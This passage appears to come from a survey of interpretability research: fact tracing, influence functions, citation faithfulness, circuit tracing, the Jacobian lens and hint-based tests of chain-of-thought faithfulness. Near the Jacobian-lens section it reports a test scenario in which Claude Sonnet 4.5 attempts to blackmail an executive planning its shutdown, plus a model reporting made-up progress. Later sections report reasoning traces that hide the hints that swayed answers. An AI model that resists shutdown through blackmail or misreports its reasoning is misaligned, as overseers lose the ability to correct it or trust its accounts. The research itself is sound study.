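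In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested, fact by fact, whether edits work best at the layers where the tracing effect is strongest, as they should if tracing shows where a fact is stored. For 652 facts that the model GPT-J completed correctly, they measured the tracing effect at various layers and then edited the fact at the same layers. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised that only to 94.8%.

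Edits made with ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, apparently because a change in one layer can override what other layers contribute. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can control the answer, but it doesn't show that the fact was stored there. Hase and colleagues studied only simple facts, in models of up to six billion parameters.

Later work has reproduced the tracing results but not made them more precise. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) did so in a newer model, Gemma-2-2B. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same concentration in the early and middle layers of models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. But the layer depends on how the prompt is worded. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layers 16, 12 and 20 for three phrasings.

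Edits also succeed less often in conditions closer to ordinary use. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), ROME's success on one set of questions fell from 95.5% under the usual test to 58.5% under a more realistic one. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) still cites Hase and colleagues' result as a reason to doubt that tracing is worth the effort as a first step in editing.

For the drug question, tracing would at least test whether the model uses the information in its activations, since it changes them and measures the effect on the answer. But the activation it restores may carry everything the model has retrieved about the drug so far, including both the trial and the lawsuit. Tracing could therefore show that the model's "yes" depends on recognising the drug's name without showing which stored information about the drug mattered.

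### Names that seem familiar

Recognising a name is partly separate from knowing facts about the thing it names. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find directions that mark whether a model recognises an athlete, a film or another named thing. Steering a model along these directions could make it refuse questions about things it knew, or invent details about things it did not know when it would otherwise have declined to answer.

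In March 2025 Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues reported a related mechanism in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, the model declined unfamiliar questions by default, and "known entity" circuits overrode that default, sometimes wrongly. Sify's *AI Hallucinations Are a Lie* reports that the researchers caused this error on purpose by boosting the familiarity features and suppressing the refusal pathway for a made-up person, Michael Batkin. Claude then confidently invented facts about him.

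This suggests how some confabulation (false but plausible detail given without intent to deceive) arises. Suppose the drug's name appeared in many headlines but the model retained almost nothing about its side effects. The name would trigger the familiarity signal, which would switch off the refusal, and the model would continue with whatever sounded likely. The Batkin experiment shows that the signal can lead a model to invent details, but not what share of everyday confabulation starts this way.

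The signal does not always govern behaviour, either. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) examined a family of Polish language models that fluently wrote biographies of invented athletes, even though their activations marked the names as unknown almost perfectly. The signal was already near its ceiling in the model with 1.5 billion parameters, but the one with 11 billion still hardly ever declined to write a biography.

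Fame alone does not reliably predict when models make errors. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models chose between two scientists, and every model setting made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. The error rate of one GPT setting fell from 13.5% to 8.2%. The fame scores came from Wikipedia page views, page length and links, so they may not match how familiar each scientist is to a model.

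### Back to the training text

Even a researcher who knew which information the model used would not know where it came from. Influence functions try to answer that by estimating how a model's output would change if one piece of training text had been missing. Retraining the model without each text in turn would give the answer directly, but at an impossible cost. For a training text z and an answer q, the estimate is

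influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the model's prediction error, and the gradient ∇L lists how fast that error changes as each parameter changes. H describes how the average training error curves around the final parameters. For a simple example that ignores H, suppose a model has two parameters and the gradient for the answer "yes" is (3, −1). A trial report with gradient (2, 1) scores (3 × 2) + (−1 × 1) = 5, so training on it made "yes" more likely. A forum post with gradient (−1, 2) scores (3 × −1) + (−1 × 2) = −5, so training on it made "yes" less likely.

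The formula assumes that training ended at a minimum of the error, which is seldom true of neural networks, and a language model's H is far too large to invert exactly. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether approximate versions find the right text. They trained a small model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that supported certain facts. For each of the 261 facts that only the first model had learned, they looked at the ten sentences that one of the best methods rated most influential. Only 19% of these sentences named both things that the fact connected, such as Paris and France, and another 66% named just one.

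Some of those sentences may have mattered. But removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on facts that Wikipedia covered well by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%, so the model was evidently learning much of what it knew from indirect evidence, or guessing from common patterns. Sindlinger and colleagues report a similar finding by Ruis and colleagues, who studied larger models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55% of cases. The "yes" about the drug may also come from thousands of sentences about the drug, the disease and risk in general, rather than from any single report.

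Text matching is simpler. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches the training text of the OLMo models for passages that match an answer. For each word in the answer, it finds the longest run of tokens that starts there and appears verbatim in the training text. It drops runs that lie inside longer ones and links the rest to the documents that contain them. A sorted index of the whole corpus makes the search fast. In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a short biography of Celine Dion yields matches such as "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began".

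A match with a training document proves that the model had a chance to learn those words. A long, unusual match also suggests memorisation, but it does not prove the model learned the fact from that document, or that the answer would have been different without it. A common phrase may occur in thousands of documents. The lack of a match proves even less, because the model may have reworded its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports tests on computer code in which renaming the variables broke up the matching runs, and the true source of longer passages no longer ranked first.

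Both approaches need the training text, and influence functions also need the model's parameters. Someone who asks ChatGPT the drug question has neither, so they cannot search the training text for the trial report, estimate its influence or find out whose work the answer draws on. Searching the open web would show that a report exists, but not that OpenAI trained on it.

### Citations that the answer did not depend on

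Many systems search for documents, give the model passages from them and have it cite those passages. The researcher can then check whether a cited trial supports the answer. But *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) points out that a passage can support a statement without having contributed to it. The model may answer from memory and then attach a passage that seems to fit. A citation is faithful only if the answer depends on the cited document.

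In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested how easily a model can be led to cite a different passage. They gave a seven-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, five passages per question and asked it to cite one for each sentence of its answer. Then they copied four words from one of its sentences into a passage it had not cited for that sentence, and asked again. When asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model had named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon.

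The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of sentences on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The planted words caused all these moves, because without them the model would have repeated its original citation. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that other teams had developed from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully, though the experiment could have missed differences smaller than about seven points.

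These rates do not measure how many citations are unfaithful overall, because even a citation that stays in place may have been added after the model answered from memory. The rates are consistent with *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), which looked inside another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found that its decisions about citing relied heavily on shallow cues such as matching names.

Reading the cited trial is still useful for checking whether the claim has support. To find out whether the model's answer depended on the trial, the researcher can paste the abstract into the prompt, swap the disease rates of the treated and untreated patients, and ask again. If the answer is still yes and cites the same trial, it did not come from those numbers.

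## Tracing reasoning inside the network

Swapping the rates in an abstract can show whether a model's answer depended on them, but not how the model used them. Showing how requires evidence of intermediate steps, which are results the model derives from the question and then uses to reach its answer. Researchers have mostly studied questions with one obvious hidden step. For example, a person asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas would think of Texas and then Austin. A language model might also identify Texas first, or it might skip that step because it learned from its training text that "Austin" often follows "Dallas" and "capital".

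### A wiring diagram for one prompt

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Haiku with circuit tracing, a four-step method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe in full in *Circuit Tracing*.

1. Build a more readable model. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the feed-forward steps. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the vector it receives. A transcoder takes the vector entering a feed-forward step and helps predict what that step and all later ones will add, using only a few active features. Putting it in place of the feed-forward steps gives a replacement model.
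2. Correct it for one prompt. The replacement model makes errors, so the researchers add the missing amounts back as fixed quantities. They also copy the attention patterns, which set how much each position in the text draws on the others, from the original model. On that prompt, the corrected version now gives the same output as the original.
3. Draw an attribution graph. With the attention patterns fixed, the contributions that features make to later features simply add up. Each contribution is the feature's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. If a Texas feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it contributes 2. The graph links input tokens, active features, error terms and possible outputs in this way. The researchers remove weak links and group similar features by hand.
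4. Test the graph on the original model. They suppress or boost features there and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for "capital" and "state" activated features that make the model likely to name a capital city. Both routes led to features that promote "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features in the original model with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". An association between Dallas and Austin alone would not explain this change. The graph also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used both the two-step route through Texas and the direct association.

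The replacement model can misrepresent how many steps the original model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested transcoders on a small logical network whose workings were known. A transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step links that produced the same behaviour, and the usual penalty on active features can encourage this. The paper also reported preliminary evidence from real language models, where different kinds of transcoder sometimes produced sharply different accounts of the same behaviour. The direct link from Dallas to Austin is more doubtful than the Texas step, which looks fairly safe because the error removes steps instead of inventing them and the California test used the original model.

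### Sums and rhymes

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds 36 and 59 to get 95. One group of features estimated the total at roughly 92, while another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the total ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The researchers suggest that it learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of adding during training.

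The researchers also studied how the model writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line ending in "grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed them, the second line ended in "habit". When they added features for "green", the model wrote a line ending in "green". The model had a candidate rhyme before it began the line and built the line towards it, even though it produces only one token at a time.

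These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Because the method copies the model's attention patterns, it cannot explain why the model drew on one part of the text and not another. The error terms, which stand for computation that nobody has interpreted, can be large. *Circuit Tracing* reports that the biggest replacement model, before correction, matched the original model's most likely next token on only half of prompts.

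Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have rebuilt the method for small open models, including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. One of the resulting libraries, *circuit-tracer*, draws the graphs and lets users set features to any value and see how the output changes.

### The Jacobian lens

Circuit tracing requires a large second network and a new graph for every prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which takes less compute. For any layer and any position in the text, the lens gives a ranked list of words that the activation there tends to make the model output, either immediately or later. Unlike circuit tracing, it doesn't show how features connect.

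The researchers first compute one matrix for each layer ℓ:

J_ℓ = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ( ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t )

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream vector at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the vector after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The expression in brackets is a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the final vector would change if someone nudged each number in the earlier one very slightly. The team averaged these tables over 1,000 pieces of ordinary text. To read an activation, they then compute

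lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm( J_ℓ h_ℓ ) )

The matrix J_ℓ stands in for all the remaining layers. The function norm rescales the result, and the model's own output matrix, W_U, gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Averaging an activation's effects across texts separates what it represents from how the model uses it in a particular text. In an invented example, a researcher nudges an activation in the same direction in four different texts and records how the scores of two words change.

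| Text | Change for "spider" | Change for "eight" |
|---|---|---|
| Question about how many legs a spider has | 1 | 4 |
| Children's story about a spider | 3 | 0 |
| Report of a spider bite | 2 | −1 |
| Question about what spiders eat | 2 | −3 |
| Average | 2 | 0 |

Across all four texts, the direction promotes "spider", and its effects on "eight" cancel out. The lens would therefore label it "spider", the hidden step in the question about legs, even though the direction seems to mean "eight" when we look only at that question.

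Older tools often missed intermediate reasoning steps. The logit lens applies the output matrix directly to an intermediate activation, as if the later layers changed nothing, and in earlier layers it mostly produces fragments. The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output, so it tends to skip to the answer. On a question with the hidden step "Mars" and the answer "red", it gave "red" from well before the model's midpoint onwards. The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red".

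The basic readout is easy to reproduce. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applied the lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using a prompt about the animal that spins webs. "Spiders" ranked first at layers 22 to 24, and words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it at the top at layer 25. The logit lens did not show "spider" until after layer 26.

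### A small component with a large effect

A word that the lens lists may not affect the model's answer, so Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to change activations as well as read them. Each word in the vocabulary has a lens vector, which is a direction in the residual stream. To swap two words, the researchers measure how much of each vector an activation contains and exchange the amounts. An activation with 3 units of "soccer" and 0.5 of "rugby" ends up with 0.5 of "soccer" and 3 of "rugby", and is otherwise unchanged. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the answer. After they swapped "Soccer" with "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

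They also measured how much of an activation the lens can read. They approximated each activation as a sum of a few lens vectors, typically no more than 25, and called the set of all such sums the J-space. This approximation is the activation's readable component. After subtracting what random directions of the same size would explain, the readable component accounted for at most 10% of the variance in activations at any layer.

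The readable component had most of the influence on what the model reported, though it made up a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance in each concept vector. To build these vectors without using the lens, the team recorded the activation after a request such as "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into its readable component and the remainder, scaled the two parts to equal size, and repeated the swaps with each. As targets, they chose concepts that had not been among the model's ten most likely answers.

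| What the researchers swapped | Target reached the top five outputs |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors themselves | 88% |
| Readable component of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

Even the 5% seems to have worked through the readable component. The effect fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant lens readings at their original values to stop later layers from writing the new concept back in.

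Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, explain how so small a component can matter so much. They show that the averaged Jacobian gives a direction v the strength

strength(v) = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c

where a is the average size of the effect that a nudge along v has on the final layer, ρ_τ measures how steady that effect is from one later token to the next, and ρ_c measures how similar it is across contexts. The last two run from 0 to 1. A direction with a = 4 and both other values at 0.9 has a strength of 3.24. One with a much larger effect, a = 10, but a context score of only 0.1 has a strength of 0.9 if ρ_τ is again 0.9. Variance appears nowhere in the formula, and Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the lens favours can account for almost any share of it.

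The 10% figure therefore does not mean that the lens reads a tenth of what the model represents, and *J-Space* warns against treating variance as an amount of information. The formula also suggests that the lens will favour a document's topic, which stays the same for many tokens, and miss grammatical information, which changes from word to word. Ostrow and colleagues confirmed this bias in four open models, though with one dataset and one layer per model, and they propose variants tuned to faster changes. They also caution that an average of many Jacobians may not behave like any one of them, which is a good reason to check each reading with an intervention.

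The team chose lens vectors for their effect on the words the model produces, so it is not very surprising that changing the vectors changes its output. Evidence that the model reasons with them has to come from steps that don't appear in its output.

### Hidden steps that change the answer

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal. Gurnee and colleagues found "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with one hidden step, the predicted new answer ranked first after similar swaps in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

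Swapping the hidden step took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This counts against the objection that the vector for "spider" already contains some "eight", so that swapping it changes the answer directly. If that were so, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

The team also built vectors for the hidden steps without the lens, using prompts that implied the same thing in different ways, and split these vectors as before. On 90 questions, swapping the readable component changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, about as often as swapping lens vectors (60%). Swapping the remainder, which held most of the variance, did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers held the relevant lens readings fixed. This is stronger evidence than the sports experiment, because the model used the concept to work something out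 and never had to name it.

The lens also shows longer chains of reasoning. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 rose to the top of the lens's list about 71% of the way through the network, followed by 42 and, in the final layers, 49. In a test on rhyme, Sonnet 4.5 answered the line "The soldier marched into the night" with one ending in "the coming fight". The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and swapping it for "light" at every position in the text changed the ending to "the morning light". The planned rhyme had affected the word before it, which agrees with circuit-tracing results from an older model.

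A model can use the same internal concept to answer different questions. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a single swap of France for China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. Swaps were much less reliable in the wider test, where the right new answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. They tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens, as it was for number words. The model may handle small numbers in another way, or it may represent them in directions that the lens does not match.

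### Work that bypasses the readable part

A model does much of its work without a readable step. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's internal representation. The model then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when told to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" in every case, so a word's appearance in the lens does not prove that the model used it for the task.

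In another test, the model had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking their length. It broke the lines in about the right places, though the lens showed no numbers. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing those in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not affect where the model broke its lines.

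The team then removed the ten strongest lens vectors at each position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. Over the widest range, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Performance was almost unchanged on multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text is favourable and finding answers in a passage. On translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets, it fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on mathematical word problems held up much better when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly, probably because the written steps replaced some of the internal reasoning.

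In the drug question, a "yes" may therefore come from a well-practised association that never passes through the readable component. Even if neither "trial" nor "lawsuit" appears in the lens, the model may still have used one or both.

The lens can also show judgements that a model leaves out of its reply. During an audit, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported made-up progress in interpretability instead. At one position in the results, the lens showed many words such as "fake", "fraud" and "injection", which suggests that the model had taken the results for an attempt to manipulate it.

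Another experiment used a staged scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 had the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", it did so in 13 of 180, and the share of runs in which it wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Neel Nanda, in a commentary that Anthropic invited, points out that removing the vectors may simply have stopped the model from writing those words in its reasoning, which would affect everything it wrote afterwards.

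### Outside assessments

Nanda found convincing evidence that models keep intermediate results in some kind of working memory, and regards the lens as an imperfect way to access it. Nanda and two colleagues tested the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They reproduced the findings on translation between languages and on typing errors, and had moderate success when they asked the model to hold a concept in mind while copying a text. They could not replicate the poetry and arithmetic results, perhaps because of mistakes in the experiments or because Qwen is a weaker model. On questions with a hidden step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the step. Nanda suspects that their questions were too easy and paired words with closely related vectors, such as "France" and "Paris". The lens thus clearly detects something in a model other than Claude, but its most striking results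 so far come from Anthropic's own models.

Nanda expects the lens to be more useful for coming up with explanations of odd behaviour than for confirming them. The lens finds the quantities a model is working with but shows little about how the model computes them.

Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, inspired Anthropic's study. According to the theory, many specialised processes in the brain work separately, and a small shared channel makes selected information available to all of them. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the study a landmark and see many parallels with the theory, including the limited capacity of the readable component. About 25 lens vectors are active at once, but many overlap in meaning. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated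 words, only about six of the words it had read were present at any point, and one or two in any single layer.

Dehaene and Naccache also stress the differences between the brain's workspace and the J-space. The brain sustains its workspace through loops of activity, whereas a language model passes each token through its layers once. According to the theory, the brain's workspace should have specialised cells, while the J-space shares its neurons with everything else the model does. In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache asked for stricter tests, and Anthropic ran several. In one, a passage mentioned croissants and the Louvre, and the model had to name a country other than the one implied. Removing the vector for "France" from the earlier readable layers made the model wrongly name France about five times as often, but hardly affected its ability to name France when asked. Dehaene and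 Naccache compare this with the prefrontal cortex's role in holding back automatic responses. Whether any of this bears on consciousness is disputed, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences.

### How much remains unread

In early 2023, Bowman said that no technique gave a satisfactory account of the reasoning behind a model's output. For some short questions, researchers can now identify a step that appears in neither the question nor the answer, roughly locate where it arises in the network, and predict how the answer will change when they replace it. Their predictions are correct in just over half to about two-thirds of cases, depending on the model. This explains part of the computation without relying on the model's own account of its reasoning.

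The lens and circuit tracing both leave much unexplained. At least 90% of the variance in activations lies outside the component that the lens can read, and circuit tracing gave satisfying insight on only a quarter of prompts. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens returns noise. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or whether they contain such content in a form the lens cannot read. Even in the middle layers, some of the lens's lists make no sense to them. They also cannot predict which tasks will depend on the readable component.

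Two other limits matter more for the drug question. The basic lens has one vector per token, so it breaks up phrases such as "prompt injection" and would do the same to most drug names. The researchers have begun to extend it to phrases. The lens also returns a list of words without the relations between them, the difficulty Chalmers raised about features. With an open model, a researcher could use the lens to replace "trial" with "lawsuit" and see whether the model still answers "yes", but could not read off what result the model attributed to the trial.

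## Whether written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

Most people who want to know how a model reached an answer read its reasoning trace and never look at its activations. Many researchers rely on the trace too. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), where "CoT" stands for "chain of thought", estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used traces treated them as a way to make a model interpretable. Among 42 papers on medical AI, 16 did so.

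Traces are worth taking seriously because a model can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass through its layers, but it can write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue from there. If the researcher pastes in twelve trials of the drug and asks for the overall disease rate, the model probably can't do all the arithmetic in one pass, so the running totals in the trace are likely to be the ones it uses.

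But the trace need not include everything that affected the answer. The prompt affects both the trace and the answer, so if the researcher mentions expecting a yes, that remark can sway the answer directly. It can also influence which trials are covered in the trace without appearing there.

### Planting a hint

The usual test of faithfulness gives the model a reason to change its answer and checks whether the trace mentions that reason.

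1. The researchers ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer, say C.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours A.
3. They keep only the questions on which the model switches to A.
4. They read those traces and count how many mention the hint.

The measure is

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose trace mentions the hint ÷ all answers that switched to the hinted option

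If 60 answers change to the hinted option and the hint appears in 15 of their traces, the rate is 15 ÷ 60 = 25%. The other 45 traces contain other reasons for choosing that option.

Some answers would have switched without the hint, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose each question has four options, and 10 answers switched to each of the two options that were neither the original answer nor the hinted one. Then about 10 of the 60 switches probably happened by chance, and a corrected rate would be 15 ÷ 50 = 30%.

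The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023), which biased prompts from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, by suggesting an answer or reordering the options. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning traces did not mention the cause. A forum essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, describes the result as refuting a naive picture in which the question produces the trace and the trace alone produces the answer.

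Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces. They used six kinds of hint, with questions from MMLU, which covers dozens of academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace is not necessarily complete. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints more often, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

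### Twelve open models, and the trouble with judges

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to a wrong option. One hint only changed the order of the options and rarely worked. The other five produced 10,276 switched answers, and the hint was acknowledged in the reasoning traces for 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference and mattered less than the kind of hint. Two models with 32 billion parameters, for example, had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

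| Hint | Switched answers | Trace acknowledges the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate in Young's study was 74.8%, almost double the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young's hints were blunter, and the model may have changed since the earlier study. The two studies may also have used different standards for what counts as an acknowledgement. Both used another language model to judge the traces. Young's main judge was Claude Sonnet 4, but a second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models, put the overall rate at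 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the rate was 98.9% with the second method and 68.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.

*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* traces part of the discrepancy to the choice of judge. An automated system at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the study's human-designed experiments on thirty models. This study too found DeepSeek-R1 far more faithful than Chen and colleagues had. But Claude 3 Opus, a judge from about the time of the original study, found many fewer acknowledgements than the newer Claude Opus 4.8 did in the same traces, which brought the rate close to the published figure. Nobody has a set of correct labels to show which judge is right. It is therefore safest to compare faithfulness rates between models that the same judge assessed on the same hints, and the 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is weak evidence about any other model.

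In a second study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) looked at where models acknowledge a hint. In 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint, Young searched the trace and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint, because many people read only the answer.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
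| Trace omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

In the extreme case of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of the traces contained hint-related words, but none of the 819 answers did. Anyone who reads only the answers will therefore miss most of the influences that appear in the traces.

The keyword search probably overstates how openly the traces report the use of hints. The list included words such as "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", which turn up in ordinary reasoning and have many chances to appear in a trace of several thousand tokens. A trace can also mention a hint without showing that the answer relied on it, for example if it names the professor and then justifies the same option as if the professor's opinion had made no difference. Of the cases with the professor hint, only 2.4% had no matching word in either the trace or the answer, but Claude Sonnet 4 classified the trace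 as depending on the hint in only 53.9%.

Models also acknowledge correct hints less often than incorrect ones. All thirty models in the Redwood study did so, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Excluding questions that a model sometimes got right unaided reduced the gap to 19 points. Young's first study cites a similar result from Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

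One possible reason is that a correct hint helps the model find a valid argument, which then makes up most of the trace. In the drug question, if a colleague's correct guess in the prompt leads the model to answer yes, the researcher may mistake the trace for independent support for the guess.

### Removing, altering and replacing the trace

Hint experiments can show that a trace left something out, but not whether the steps it contains affected the answer. Lanham and colleagues (2023) investigated this by altering the trace. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) describes four of their tests. To illustrate them, suppose the model's trace says that 12 of 1,000 untreated patients and 24 of 1,000 treated patients fell ill, and the model concludes that the drug raises the risk.

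| Test | Change in the drug case | Result if the answer depends on what the trace says |
|---|---|---|
| Early answer | Ask for a yes or no without any reasoning | The answer may change |
| Added mistake | Change 24 to 6 | The answer becomes no |
| Paraphrase | Write that twice as many treated patients fell ill | The answer stays yes |
| Filler | Put dots in place of the trace | The answer may change |

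Mehta ran the early-answer test on four models, using 100 grade-school arithmetic problems and one trace per problem. Reasoning changed the answer 54% of the time for GPT-5.2, 44% for DeepSeek-v3.2, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26% for Gemini 3 Flash. In the remaining cases, the model gave the same answer without writing anything first.

These figures may be unreliable. When Mehta sampled five traces per problem instead of one, the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 27% to 89%. The model writes each trace separately, so sampling more of them should not change how often an average trace alters the answer. The increase therefore probably reflects a measurement error.

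The test also has a more basic weakness, because a large model that finds the questions easy would score as unfaithful even if everything in its traces were accurate. Similarly, a person who knows at once that 12 × 12 is 144 can still write out correct working without needing it. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* discusses this problem and reports Lanham and colleagues' finding that a model with 13 billion parameters depended more on its traces than smaller or larger models from the same family did.

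Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, checked whether different tests agree about the same traces, using three models with three to eight billion parameters. The hint test classed at least 80% of the traces behind switched answers as unfaithful. The researchers then replaced those traces with three dots. For the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, this changed 20 to 40% of the answers that had followed a professor's hint. For the other two models, the share was mostly below 20%.

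They also trained the models to forget individual reasoning steps, then asked for the answer without a trace. For Llama-3.2-3B, forgetting at least one step changed the answer in half or more of the cases they could test. So a trace can omit the hint and still contain steps connected to the answer. But this test is easy to pass, because the whole trace counts as faithful if just one step influences the answer.

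Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many of these traces are incomplete rather than unfaithful. A model does many things in parallel, and a short text has to leave most of them out. To support this, they sampled many traces for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B with the professor hint, that chance rose to nearly 90% at k = 16.

That is weaker support than it sounds. If each trace has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is

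1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

A researcher who reads one trace would still miss the hint 87% of the time. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in metadata or when black squares marked the suggested option.

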